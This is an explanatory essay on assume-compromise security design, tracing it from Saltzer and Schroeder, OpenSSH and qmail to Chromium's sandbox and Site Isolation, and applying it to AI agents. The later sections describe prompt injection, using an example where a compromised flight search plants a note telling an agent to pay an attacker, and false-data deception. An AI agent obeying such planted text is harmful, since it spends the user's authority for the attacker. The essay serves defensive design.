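# Assume-compromise design in browser and operating-system security as a model for AI agents

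## What does it mean to assume that part of a system is compromised?

Assume-compromise design means building a computer system so that damage stays limited even after an attacker controls one of its parts. Engineers still try to keep attackers out, but they also decide in advance what a compromised part will be able to reach. The idea developed in the shared operating systems of the 1960s and 1970s. Browser makers adopted it in the late 2000s, when they began to run the code that reads web pages in a sandbox, a process that the operating system blocks from accessing most of the machine. Some security researchers now urge developers to apply it to AI agents, programs that let a language model act on a user's behalf. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need the same design rules that have guided the security of other software for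 five decades.

For example, a mail program that receives email for everybody on a shared computer has to extract an address from the header of each message. Headers come in so many odd forms that the code for this is long and fiddly. In 2003 a researcher, Mark Dowd, found a security flaw in that code in Sendmail, for years the most popular mail program on the internet. An attacker could take complete control of the machine by sending a message with a specially built header.

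One response is prevention: find the faulty lines, fix them, and look for others like them. Another is containment, which means limiting what a compromised or fooled part can do, so that a mistake in reading an address doesn't give an attacker the whole computer. The mistake did so here because Sendmail ran as root, the Unix account with access to every file. According to a Stanford University lecture on dividing programs into compartments, Sendmail needed root to open the network port on which mail arrives, and most systems let it keep root afterwards so that it could write to users' mailboxes. If the address-reading code ran in its own process, with access only to the incoming message, the bug would remain, but an attacker who exploited it could make the program produce a wrong address and could not read anybody's files.

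Prevention has to work against every bug, including those nobody has found yet, and Sendmail had a poor record of it. Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, counted fourteen announced security holes in Sendmail during 1996 and 1997, then stopped counting. Containment only has to work at one boundary, but that boundary is also software and can have bugs, so its designers want it small.

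### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic statement of these ideas. By then, testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and in all of them ordinary users could write programs that got at information they had no right to. Since "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

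Least privilege, the best known of the eight, is the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Its main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. A less often mentioned benefit is that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine, because fewer held it.

Complete mediation is the principle that software must check that every access to every object is authorized, not just check once at the start of a session. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from this that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that its designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, since the permissions may have changed in the meantime.

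Whatever does the checking becomes a trusted part, meaning that its failure breaks the security of the whole system. The term misleads newcomers because it describes how much the system depends on the part, not whether the part is reliable. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be simple and small because a mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use. Normal users never try the path, so people have to find the mistake by reading the code line by line.

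A system can check every access and still allow a harmful one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" of how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's Fortran compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX. It kept usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and let it overwrite the bills.

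Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's having authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the company that had licensed it, with no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Nobody had broken into the compiler, its code had been correct when it was written, and the operating system had performed its check. A program in this position is a confused deputy, meaning that an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority.

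The obvious repairs don't work. If the compiler rejects the name of the billing file, other sensitive files in SYSX remain exposed, and programmers must update the list whenever someone adds one. If it rejects everything in SYSX, it blocks users who are entitled to write there. Tymshare's staff tried adding a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that names an object and grants access to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging file. A customer without access to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it.

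The compiler's licence is an example of what security engineers call ambient authority, which is access that comes with the session and applies to every action, whatever prompted it. Similarly, once a user has signed in to a bank, the browser normally includes the login with every request it sends to the bank.

### How OpenSSH separates its privileges

OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to distant computers, applies these principles. Its server, sshd, must exchange data with anyone on the internet who connects, before it can establish who they are. It also needs root privileges, because it uses the computer's secret key, consults the password database and starts processes as other users. When a single process did all this, an exploitable error anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

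*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how sshd divides its work between two processes. When a connection arrives, sshd starts a process called the monitor, which keeps root privileges. The monitor immediately starts a second process, the child, which gives up its privileges. The child switches to a user identity that nothing else on the machine uses and makes an empty, read-only directory the root of its file system, so it has no files to open. It then takes over all communication with the network, including parsing packets and decompressing data. Provos and colleagues assume that a bug in the child gives an adversary complete control of it.

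The child cannot log anyone in by itself. It sends requests to the monitor over a private channel between the two processes, and a table in the monitor's code lists the few requests that are valid before login. At the start, the child may request only some numbers for setting up encryption and one signature that proves the server's identity. After that, the only valid request is to look up a user name. The child may submit a password or a key for checking only after the monitor has handled that request. If the child sends a request that the table does not permit at that moment, the monitor shuts down.

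The monitor's replies are limited too. It sends the child a finished signature, not the server's private key, and it reports whether a login succeeded without sending any password records. An attacker who has captured the child can therefore submit password guesses, which anyone on the internet could already do.

When the monitor accepts a login, the child packs up the state of the connection, including its encryption keys and packet counters, and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which runs as the logged-in user, with only that user's rights, and continues the session from the saved state. The new child unpacks most of that state itself, so that corrupted data cannot harm the monitor. A few operations, such as creating a terminal, still need root. The monitor creates the terminal and passes the child an open handle to it, which is a capability in Hardy's sense.

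Provos and colleagues reviewed five past security holes in OpenSSH or its libraries and worked out how privilege separation would have affected each.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | Attacker's gain without the split | Attacker's gain with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in a function that processes packets | Anybody who connected | Root | A process without privileges |
| Memory error in zlib, an outside compression library | Possibly anybody who connected | Root | A process without privileges |
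| Error in challenge-response login code | Anybody who connected | Root | A process without privileges |
| Off-by-one error in the code for channels | Logged-in users | Root | The rights they already had |
| Error in passing Kerberos login tickets | Logged-in users | Root | The rights they already had |

This exercise deserves somewhat less weight because it was done on paper, by the people who had built the fix. But some of the holes were unknown when they wrote the split, which makes it a fairer test than hindsight alone. The zlib flaw was also in somebody else's code, so no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it.

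Provos and colleagues made the split by changing only about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference within the measurement error. Counting libraries, about a third of the code still ran with privileges, so if errors are spread evenly through the source, roughly two thirds of future ones would give an attacker no new privileges. Provos and colleagues acknowledged that a captured child process can still use up memory and processor time, and can open network connections to nearby machines that trust the server's address.

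In 2024 researchers found a timing flaw in sshd's privileged code that let an attacker run commands as root on common Linux systems without logging in. Developers had accidentally removed an earlier safeguard against it. Red Hat's edition of OpenSSH had a closely related flaw, but it was in the unprivileged child process, so its immediate impact was lower.

More than twenty years later, OpenSSH's developers are still extending this separation and reducing how much code an attacker can reach. Their notes describe the separation as mandatory. *Splitting sshd* (2024) sets out a plan to put all privileged code in a different program from all unprivileged code. OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) moved the login code into a separate program with its own memory, and *release 10.5* (2026) rearranged a check so that strangers can reach less of the code that parses keys.

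Phone makers applied containment to every program. On a traditional desktop computer, a program can open any file that the user running it can open. Android instead gives each app its own Unix user identity, so it separates apps with the mechanism built to separate people sharing a computer. Apple's iOS likewise runs each third-party app in a sandbox. An app needs permission to use the camera or the address book. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works because an app generally has a single purpose. Its developer can choose from a fixed list of permissions, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them.

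### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote the mail program qmail because he was sick of Sendmail's security holes. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable hole in qmail, and ten years later nobody had collected. He had divided qmail into separate processes under separate accounts, much as the principle of least privilege recommends. In 2007 Bernstein concluded that this had not helped at all, and that the principle is "fundamentally wrong". He argued that cutting a program's privileges may reduce the damage from some holes but almost never fixes them.

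Bernstein's example is a helper program in Netscape, an early browser, that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined the helper so that it could not access the disk, but the library it used turned out to have a bug. An attacker who took control of the confined helper could not read the user's files, but could still steal the user's web connections by falsifying the results of every later lookup. Bernstein observed that bugs in the helper could still violate the user's security and still had to be fixed, just as before the confinement.

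Bernstein wanted programmers to shrink the trusted code instead, until most of a system consists of code that cannot hurt the user whatever it does. For example, the address-reading code in Sendmail could be allowed only to read one message and output one string. An attacker who took complete control of it could then only choose the address it outputs, which the sender of a message can do anyway. Bernstein described a similar restriction for a program that decodes JPEG pictures, which would have no access to files or the network and a cap on memory. Following his suggestions, Ariel Berkman rebuilt almost an entire picture viewer as a chain of programs restricted in this way.

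Code that handles data from several sources is harder to secure. If one process displays a list of messages, the operating system does not stop a malicious message from corrupting the others. Bernstein proposed keeping each source's data separate for as long as possible, then merging it in a small piece of carefully checked code.

This dispute is partly about words. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Thoughts on the Security of qmail* (2007) wrote that much of "eliminating trusted code" looks like an application of least privilege, and that seems right. The sandboxed picture decoder applies least privilege as far as possible. OpenSSH's pre-login child process also comes close to Bernstein's standard, since an attacker who takes it over gains little beyond what they could already do from outside.

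The main disagreement is over whether a partial limit is worth having. In a 2018 commentary on Bernstein's paper, also titled *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Colyer accepts the overall argument but doubts Bernstein's claim that least privilege brings a system no closer to security. Some evidence on this question came from qmail itself in 2020.

Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail in 2005, all of which needed gigabytes of data to trigger. Bernstein rejected the report, saying that nobody gives qmail's receiving process that much memory. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) showed that the flaws also affected a different process, qmail-local, which delivers mail to its recipient. Qualys, a security company, looked at many packaged versions of qmail and found none that limited this process's memory. With one enormous message, its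 researchers could run commands on a standard Debian installation as any user except root and a few system accounts. Bernstein replied that he runs every qmail service under a memory limit and recommends that others do so. Qualys reported in a follow-up message, *Re* (2020), that he blames the operating system's startup scripts rather than qmail.

The privilege limit did keep the attacker from taking over the machine, because the delivery process runs with the recipient's rights and never with root's. But the attacker got the users' mail, which is most of what anyone would want to protect on a mail server. This is Bernstein's complaint about half-measures. The attack counts most against relying on bug-free code. Bernstein is an unusually careful programmer, and he kept qmail much smaller than Sendmail, but he had put none of it in the kind of prison he recommends, and a known flaw remained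 for fifteen years. His own remedy, the memory limit, is a restriction that the operating system imposes from outside, whatever bugs the program contains.

Bernstein's test still seems the right one for any containment scheme. One has to look at what the compromised part can still do with its remaining privileges, and whether the user would mind, not just count the privileges the designer removed.

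### AI agents and two ways to mislead them

In an AI agent, a language model chooses what the software does next. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such agents as models that work for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The model alone only takes in text or images and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that supplies its input and carries out the actions it chooses. A tool is an operation the harness offers, such as opening a web page, clicking a button or searching a mailbox. The context window is the material the model can use at one step. It typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of the tool calls so far.

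Suppose a user asks an agent to find a flight to Paris. The harness puts the request into the context window with a list of the tools. The model produces a call to a flight search, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the window. The model then processes the longer text and produces its next call, perhaps to open an airline's page, and this repeats until it produces a final answer. Every turn adds text that a stranger may have written to the same window as the user's request. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an old weakness of computers, which store programs and data in the same memory, so an attacker can sometimes get a computer to run data as code. The separation is even weaker in an agent, because text from any source can influence what the model does next.

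Many browser agents work inside the user's own session, signed in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. This is another case of ambient authority, because a click carries the user's login whether the model chose it in response to the user's request or to a sentence on a web page. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, but an agent's harness usually receives the click without a reliable record of whose words led to it. Christodorescu and colleagues add that in many agents the model has become a central trusted part, though its behaviour is probabilistic.

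Prompt injection is text in outside content that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and the agent consults a flight search that an attacker has compromised. The attacker has put a note in the search results telling the agent to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account, and an unprotected agent may pay. The attacker hasn't exploited a memory error or captured a process on the user's machine. The agent is more like Hardy's compiler than a captured sshd child, because it used authority it really had to serve the attacker instead of the user.

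Not every instruction in outside content is an attack, which makes the problem harder. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that must summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The page shows that the issue depends on another one, so the agent summarises both. The page changed the agent's task, and the user is probably glad of it. In the researchers' view, this differs from an injection in where the text came from and how far it changed the task.

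Deception by false claims means misleading an agent about facts without giving it any instruction. Suppose the same compromised flight search returns no planted note, but falsely lists the cheap morning flight as sold out and shows an evening flight that costs $500 more. The agent books the evening flight. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who may return "malicious commands or deceptive information", but the two call for different defences. Paying a stranger was never part of the trip, so a structural control, meaning a limit that ordinary code outside the model enforces even if the model has been misled, could block the payment with a list of approved payees. But the user did ask the agent to book a flight, and the agent needs that privilege to do its job. A careful human assistant who relied on the same search results would have bought the same ticket.

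## How do browsers contain a web page that has taken over its renderer?

A web browser, like an agent, constantly handles material that strangers wrote, on a machine that holds the user's files and logins. Until the late 2000s, most browsers ran in a single process, a design dating back to NCSA Mosaic in 1993. An attacker who found an exploitable bug anywhere in that process, such as in the image-decoding code, could often do whatever the user could do on the machine.

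*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome, is split into two kinds of process. Its designers compared this split to the one in sshd. The renderer parses and runs web pages inside a sandbox. The browser process runs with the user's privileges, stores the cookies and passwords, and deals with the operating system on the renderer's behalf.

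Barth and colleagues assumed an attacker who owns a web address, can get the user to visit it, and knows of an unpatched browser bug. The address and the visitors are cheap. They estimated that the address and its certificate cost about $5, and in an earlier study they had drawn a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. The design was meant to stop such an attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user types in other programs, or reading files on the disk.

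### How Chromium divided the work in 2008

The renderer contained the HTML, stylesheet and XML parsers, the image decoders, the JavaScript interpreter and the page layout code. This code is complicated, works directly on whatever the attacker sends, and had a long record of security holes. The browser process handled cookies, browsing history, saved passwords, the address bar, downloads and network connections. Much of this work needs the disk, screen or network, so it was kept out of the renderer, which the sandbox is meant to isolate from the operating system.

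The designers didn't follow this logic everywhere. They left the error-prone work of decompressing web responses and parsing their headers in the browser process, because moving it would have slowed the browser and complicated the network code. The browser process and the renderer both parsed web addresses. Barth and colleagues say some other tasks were assigned for historical reasons.

For the most part, though, the browser process avoided interpreting anything from the web. For example, many sites supply a small icon to show beside the page's title. The browser process downloaded the icon but sent it to a renderer to decode. The renderer sent back a plain grid of pixels, which the browser process copied to the screen. An attacker who exploited a bug in the image decoder would gain control of only the renderer.

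The browser process also limited what a renderer could obtain. It received every keystroke from the operating system and passed on only those that the user typed into the page. It refused most requests for addresses that point to files on the disk. But webmail has to let people attach files, and a captured renderer that could name any file for upload could steal any file. So the browser process displayed the file-selection window itself and treated the user's choice as permission for that renderer to upload that file, which spared users an extra confirmation box. This resembles Hardy's solution for the compiler, in which the customer grants access to one file by choosing it.

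On Windows, the sandbox gave the renderer a security token that failed almost every access check the operating system made. One gap was the FAT32 file system, common on USB sticks. It has no access controls, so a compromised renderer could read and write any stick that used it.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took the 129 security flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008 and worked out which part of Chromium each one would have been in.

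| Past flaws in other browsers | In the renderer | In the browser process | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run code, 38 (about 70%) were in the renderer, and the sandbox would have contained them. Another 11 were in the browser process, and 8 of those came from poor checking of the inputs to system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. In one, a browser failed to make an address safe before passing it to the Windows function that opens other programs. Barth and colleagues concluded that further sandboxing would probably not have helped with these 8, because some part of the browser has to make those calls.

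Like the OpenSSH review, this one was done on paper by people who had worked on the design. The counts are rough, since a single Firefox entry for memory corruption often covered 20 or 30 separate bugs. The browser process was also much larger than the small trusted part that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, with about 700,000 lines of code compared with a million in the renderer.

A bug found during development provided a better test. An XML document can refer to outside content by its address, and Chromium's XML library would fetch that content and insert it into the page. An attacker's page could therefore name a file on the user's disk, or a page at the user's bank, and read the result. Barth and colleagues wrote an exploit for the bug. The browser process refused to fetch the local file, although nobody had designed the check with this bug in mind. It did fetch pages from other websites,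 because renderers routinely request content from other sites.

The 2008 design did not protect one website from another. Browsers separate websites with the same-origin policy, which stops a page from reading another origin's data. An origin is the scheme (such as https), host and port of a web address. Only the renderer enforced this policy, so an attacker who took over a renderer could obtain every website's cookies and every password stored in the browser. Barth and colleagues placed protecting websites from each other outside the design's goals, along with preventing phishing.

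This is a serious omission by Bernstein's test, since many users would mind losing their email account as much as losing their files. The reason was compatibility. Earlier research browsers had separated websites from each other, but many existing sites did not work in them, and few people would use a browser with that problem.

### One site in each renderer

Chrome closed most of this gap on desktop computers in 2018 with Site Isolation, a design in which each renderer holds pages and data from only one site. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how the design works and accounts for an attacker who fully controls a renderer and can lie to the browser process.

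A site consists of the scheme and the registered domain, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com are two origins but one site. Separating origins would have been safer, but the web let a page change its origin while running to share data with a sibling page under the same domain. Up to 13.4% of page loads did this, and pages that share data this way have to run in the same process.

When the user opens a page, the browser process works out the site from the address, chooses a renderer, and locks it to that site before any content loads. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, a lock to a specific site never changes. If the user follows a link to a different site, the browser process has to switch to another renderer. The browser process also keeps the history behind the back button, which can include half-completed forms, and sends each piece only to a renderer for the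 site it came from.

Most of the difficulty came from frames, which are pages displayed inside other pages. A news article may contain an advertisement and a video player from two other sites. Previously all three ran in one renderer, and an attacker could exploit this by loading a victim site in a frame on the attacker's own page. With Site Isolation, each site's frames run in that site's renderer. The surrounding page's renderer holds only a placeholder for another site's frame. The placeholder supports the few interactions the web allows between sites, such as sending a message, which the browser process delivers. Each renderer draws its own frames and a separate process combines them, so a page has no access to the image of another site's frame.

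Chrome's developers had to revise dozens of features to split a page across several processes. Many of these features, which included printing, spellchecking and screen reader support, had relied on having the whole page in one process. When a user searches for a word on a page, for example, Chrome now has to collect partial results from several renderers without sharing any renderer's results with the others.

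Separate processes are still not enough, because a page may legitimately load images and scripts from other sites. An attacker's page could request the user's bank statement as if it were an image. No image would appear, but the statement's data would reach the attacker's process. Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach the renderer. Unless the other site has permitted sharing, the filter withholds HTML, XML and JSON, the formats sites usually use to send private data.

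The filter cannot rely on a server's label for a response alone, because many servers label scripts as HTML. It also reads the beginning of the response to check that the content matches the label. If it cannot confirm a match, it normally lets the response through, so some private data can get past it. Reis and colleagues report that the filter blocks less than 1% of responses, most of them without any visible effect, whereas going by labels alone would have blocked 20%.

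### A forged request for another site's cookies

Suppose a user is signed in to bank.example and opens a page at evil.example in another tab. The browser process starts a renderer for the new page and locks it to evil.example. The page exploits a bug in the JavaScript interpreter to run the attacker's machine code inside that renderer. This code can skip the renderer's own same-origin checks.

The bank's cookies are not in this renderer's memory, so the attacker has to request them from the browser process. The attacker's code sends a message that asks for bank.example's cookies and falsely gives bank.example as the requesting origin. The browser process can identify which renderer sent the message, and it keeps its own record of the site each renderer is locked to. This renderer is locked to evil.example, so the browser process rejects the request.

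A renderer that is working properly checks its own requests before sending them. If the browser process receives a request that should have failed those checks, it can treat this as a sign that the renderer is compromised or malfunctioning, and shut the renderer down.

This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder asked for, a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The attacker can write anything in the message but cannot change which process it came from. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* describes a tighter restriction for cookies, where each renderer receives a cookie service that covers only origins within its own site. Websites can also mark a cookie as off limits to scripts, and often do so for logins. Chrome does not send such cookies to any renderer, even the site's own.

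The protection depends on the browser process making the check every time. *Site Isolation*, the slides of a 2019 talk by Oskov and Reis, describes a case in which Chrome's browser process did not. Browsers keep small databases for websites, and the message a renderer sent to open one included a field for its origin. The browser process accepted whatever the field contained, so any renderer that stated a false origin could list, read and delete another origin's databases. Chrome's developers fixed this by removing the field, so that a renderer could no longer supply an origin. Researchers can look for such mistakes without compromising a renderer, because they can use a debugger to make a normal one send false values. Google paid $8,000 for a related bug, which let an attacker run a script inside another site's renderer.

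An attacker can also use a cookie without seeing it. If the captured renderer requests an address at bank.example as though it were an image, the browser may attach the user's login to the request. The filter can keep the bank's reply from the attacker, but the request might still change something in the account. Here the browser is a confused deputy, and the login is ambient authority. As a defense, many sites require a secret code that they put in their own pages, which the filter normally keeps out of the attacker's renderer. Sites can also mark a cookie so that the browser leaves it out of requests that other sites start. According to Chromium's threat model, enforcement of that marking against a captured renderer is unfinished.

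### Why Spectre made the case urgent

Reis and colleagues had been working on Site Isolation for years when researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in processors, in January 2018. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in its cache, a small, fast memory.

An attacker can exploit this from an ordinary script. The script makes the processor guess wrongly and briefly run instructions that the program's own checks would have prevented. Those instructions read a secret value and then fetch one of many memory locations, chosen by that value. The processor discards the results, but the fetched location is now faster to read, so the script can work out the secret by timing each one. By repeating this, the script can read the memory of the process it runs in, including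 other websites' data, without any bug in the browser.

Browser makers could not patch this away, because running ahead is a large part of what makes processors fast. They tried to make it harder to exploit, partly by removing precise clocks, since the best-known form of the attack depends on timing. Most major browsers reduced the precision of their clocks to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond and added random variation. They also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets parts of a program share memory, because attackers could build a clock from it.

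Reis and colleagues did not consider restricting precise clocks effective. An attacker can build a clock in many other ways, or magnify the time difference until a coarse clock is enough. An attacker can also extract the secret without timing the cache. Disabling SharedArrayBuffer also disrupted legitimate web applications, including the design program AutoCAD.

Another method was to change the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code, so that the processor could not access forbidden data when it executed instructions speculatively. This slowed some workloads by up to 15%, and researchers kept finding new variants of the attack, some of which a compiler could hardly prevent. According to Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, last updated in 2021, removing every exploitable sequence of instructions is very likely impossible. Chrome's JavaScript team gave up on the approach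 as impractical.

Site Isolation limits what a Spectre attack can steal rather than preventing the attack. Chrome's developers now assume that any script can read everything in its own process, so they try to keep other sites' sensitive data out of that process. An attacker who uses only Spectre can read memory but cannot forge messages, so the relevant defenses are separate processes and the response filter. Once Site Isolation was running, Chrome restored precise clocks and SharedArrayBuffer and dropped the compiler mitigations.

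Spectre is good evidence for assume-compromise design because engineers had prepared for compromised renderers, and their preparations also worked against an attack they hadn't foreseen. But these defenses worked only against attacks within one process. Related flaws let a program read the memory of other processes or the operating system's kernel, and Reis and colleagues leave those to processor and operating system makers.

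Chrome also had to reverse part of the relaxation, because images and scripts from other sites still enter a renderer and some browsers cannot put frames from other sites in separate processes. To use SharedArrayBuffer, a page must now opt in to a mode that admits content from other origins only if those origins allow it to share the process.

### What Site Isolation achieved and what it cost

Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs, reported between 2014 and 2018, that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy and read pages from another origin. Site Isolation protects against such bugs by design, apart from its known gaps, because it puts pages from different sites in separate processes. Chrome received 9 reports of these bugs in the six months before Site Isolation launched in mid-2018 and 2 in the six months after. Site Isolation mitigated both of the later bugs.

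The drop from 9 to 2 is weak evidence by itself because the numbers are small and researchers look for bugs where they expect them to matter. Reis and colleagues expected researchers to turn to other kinds of bugs, and were already seeing reports of them. Fourteen bugs let an attacker steal images or media from other sites, which Site Isolation does not protect, and five used timing to learn something about a page in another process. The 94 earlier bugs are more convincing evidence because the argument for them depends on where the data is, not on how many people were looking.

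The main running cost was memory. Chrome compared equal groups of Windows users with and without Site Isolation for two weeks in October 2018.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderers open, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderers open, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Total browser memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB |
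| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |

The browser ran 40 to 50% more renderers, but each one did less, so total memory rose by only 9 to 13%. The time until a page first showed content rose by at most 2.25%. Going back to an earlier page slowed down more, because the browser often has that page stored and would otherwise show it almost at once. At the 25th percentile, going back took 227 milliseconds instead of 177.

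These figures depend on how people browse. When someone has several tabs open, Chrome often already has a renderer running for a site that appears in a new frame, and reuses it. In a test with only one tab open, one gaming site needed ten renderers and used 89% more memory.

Site Isolation required much more engineering work than privilege separation in OpenSSH, where developers changed or added about 4,000 lines. It took five years and around 350 contributors, who changed or added about 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. Much of that work was needed to keep existing features and websites working in a browser whose page-handling code predated multi-process browsers. A team that planned for isolation from the start would presumably have less work to do.

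Site Isolation coverage is still uneven. Chrome isolates every site on desktop computers, but on most Android phones it isolates only sites likely to hold private data, such as those the user has logged in to. It provides no Site Isolation on phones with less than about 2 GB of memory or on iPhones, where it runs on Apple's browser engine. Android users who turn on Advanced Protection Mode get isolation for every site (Bawa, 2025, *Q2 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*). Even on desktops, Chrome trusts the renderer that displays its developer tools.

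Origin isolation, the finer separation, has become more practical because Chromium now stops pages from changing their origin unless the website opts out. Memory is still an obstacle. *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) describes a trial of origin isolation that Chrome limited to higher-end devices. At the end of 2025, Microsoft still had the feature off by default in its Chromium-based browser, Edge.

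People also keep finding ways around the existing checks. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-7946* (2026) reproduces the official record of a flaw, fixed in May 2026, that let an attacker with a captured renderer bypass Site Isolation. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome's developers used Google's Gemini model early that year to search the code for vulnerabilities and found one, more than 13 years old, that let a captured renderer trick the browser into reading local files. Protecting those files from attackers was one of the main aims of the 2008 design.

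### Fixing bugs at the source

Chrome's developers never treated containment as a reason to tolerate bugs. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline that Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019, combines containment and prevention. It allows a piece of code to have at most two of these properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input.
- Its programmers wrote it in an unsafe language, such as C or C++, in which a small slip can corrupt the program's memory.
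- It runs with high privilege.

The renderer handles untrustworthy input and is written largely in C++, so it must have low privilege. If the browser process needs to handle untrustworthy data, developers can write that code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, or have a sandboxed process convert the data into a simpler format first. For example, a sandboxed process can decode a PNG image and pass on only the grid of pixels. An attacker who takes over the decoder then controls little more than the pixels, much as in Bernstein's proposal for JPEG images.

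Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that has all three properties, but some old code still breaks the rule. The guideline gives the example of the process that handles network traffic on Windows, which is written in C++, parses data from anyone on the internet, and does not run in a sandbox by default. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that the team was still experimenting with a sandbox for this process.

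Chromium's *Memory safety* explains why the developers decided to put more effort into prevention. Of 912 serious security bugs since 2015, around 70% were memory errors. Half of those were use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. According to the page, "we are reaching the limits of sandboxing and site isolation". A process is the smallest unit that Chrome can isolate, and processes use a lot of resources, especially on phones. Splitting the network process by site would make a break-in there much less serious, but it would also multiply the number of processes. Some features already couldn't ship under the Rule of 2 because starting another process for them would have used too many resources.

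The developers concluded that removing bugs had become the least resource-intensive way to stay ahead of attackers, though they still consider sandboxes necessary. They partly agree with Bernstein, but he thought that limiting privileges achieved little, while they had benefited from it and were running out of practical ways to limit privileges further.

Chrome has since switched to Rust code for decoding PNG images, and *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that the old C library is no longer in the browser that users receive. A Rust parser has also replaced the C++ one for JSON. Google reported in July 2026 that 97% of Chrome's own code passes strict compiler checks for unsafe access to blocks of memory. The Chrome team is also moving the component that makes the Site Isolation checks to Rust, and in doing so has eliminated almost all the cases in which a check failed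 because the component lacked the information it needed.

AI has sharply increased the rate at which bugs are found. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, and language models now draft fixes for most vulnerabilities. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists another 230 security fixes in September's version 153, including fixes for critical use-after-free bugs in WebGL, the browser's system for 3D graphics. Chrome's developers have been working to move a central part of WebGL into the renderer's sandbox, so that bugs there would be less useful to an attacker.

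Finding bugs this quickly strengthens the case for prevention, but 1,072 fixes in two versions also means that users had been running a browser with at least that many bugs. Google expects added safety checks in C++ to bring diminishing returns within a few years, and wants to write more of Chrome in Rust. Some of the new Rust code would run in the browser process without a sandbox, which the Rule of 2 permits. Rust prevents most memory errors, but it does not prevent a programmer from trusting the wrong messages. A browser process written in Rust could have had the same flaw in its handling of website databases, where it accepted the origin that a captured renderer gave it.

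## Why assume that an agent's model will be fooled?

Chrome's developers assume that attackers will take over renderers. Many security researchers likewise advise developers of AI agents to assume that someone will fool the model. These researchers don't all mean the same thing by this, and the difference affects how much they would let an agent do.

### A strong and a weak assumption

The strong assumption is that after the model reads outside text, an attacker chooses everything it outputs. Designers who adopt this assumption ignore how well the model resists manipulation. They work out the worst thing an attacker could do with the agent's tools, and give the agent only tools for which the user could accept that outcome. Chrome treats renderers this way, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

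The weak assumption is that the model will usually resist but will sometimes fail, so designers limit the cost of each failure.

Suppose 10,000 customers a year complain to an online shop, and its agent can refund each of them up to $50. Under the weak assumption, the shop might estimate that one customer in 100 will trick the agent, and budget $5,000 for undeserved refunds. Under the strong assumption, it would plan for all 10,000 to get the full $50, at a cost of $500,000. If it couldn't afford that, it would have to lower the limit or have a person approve refunds.

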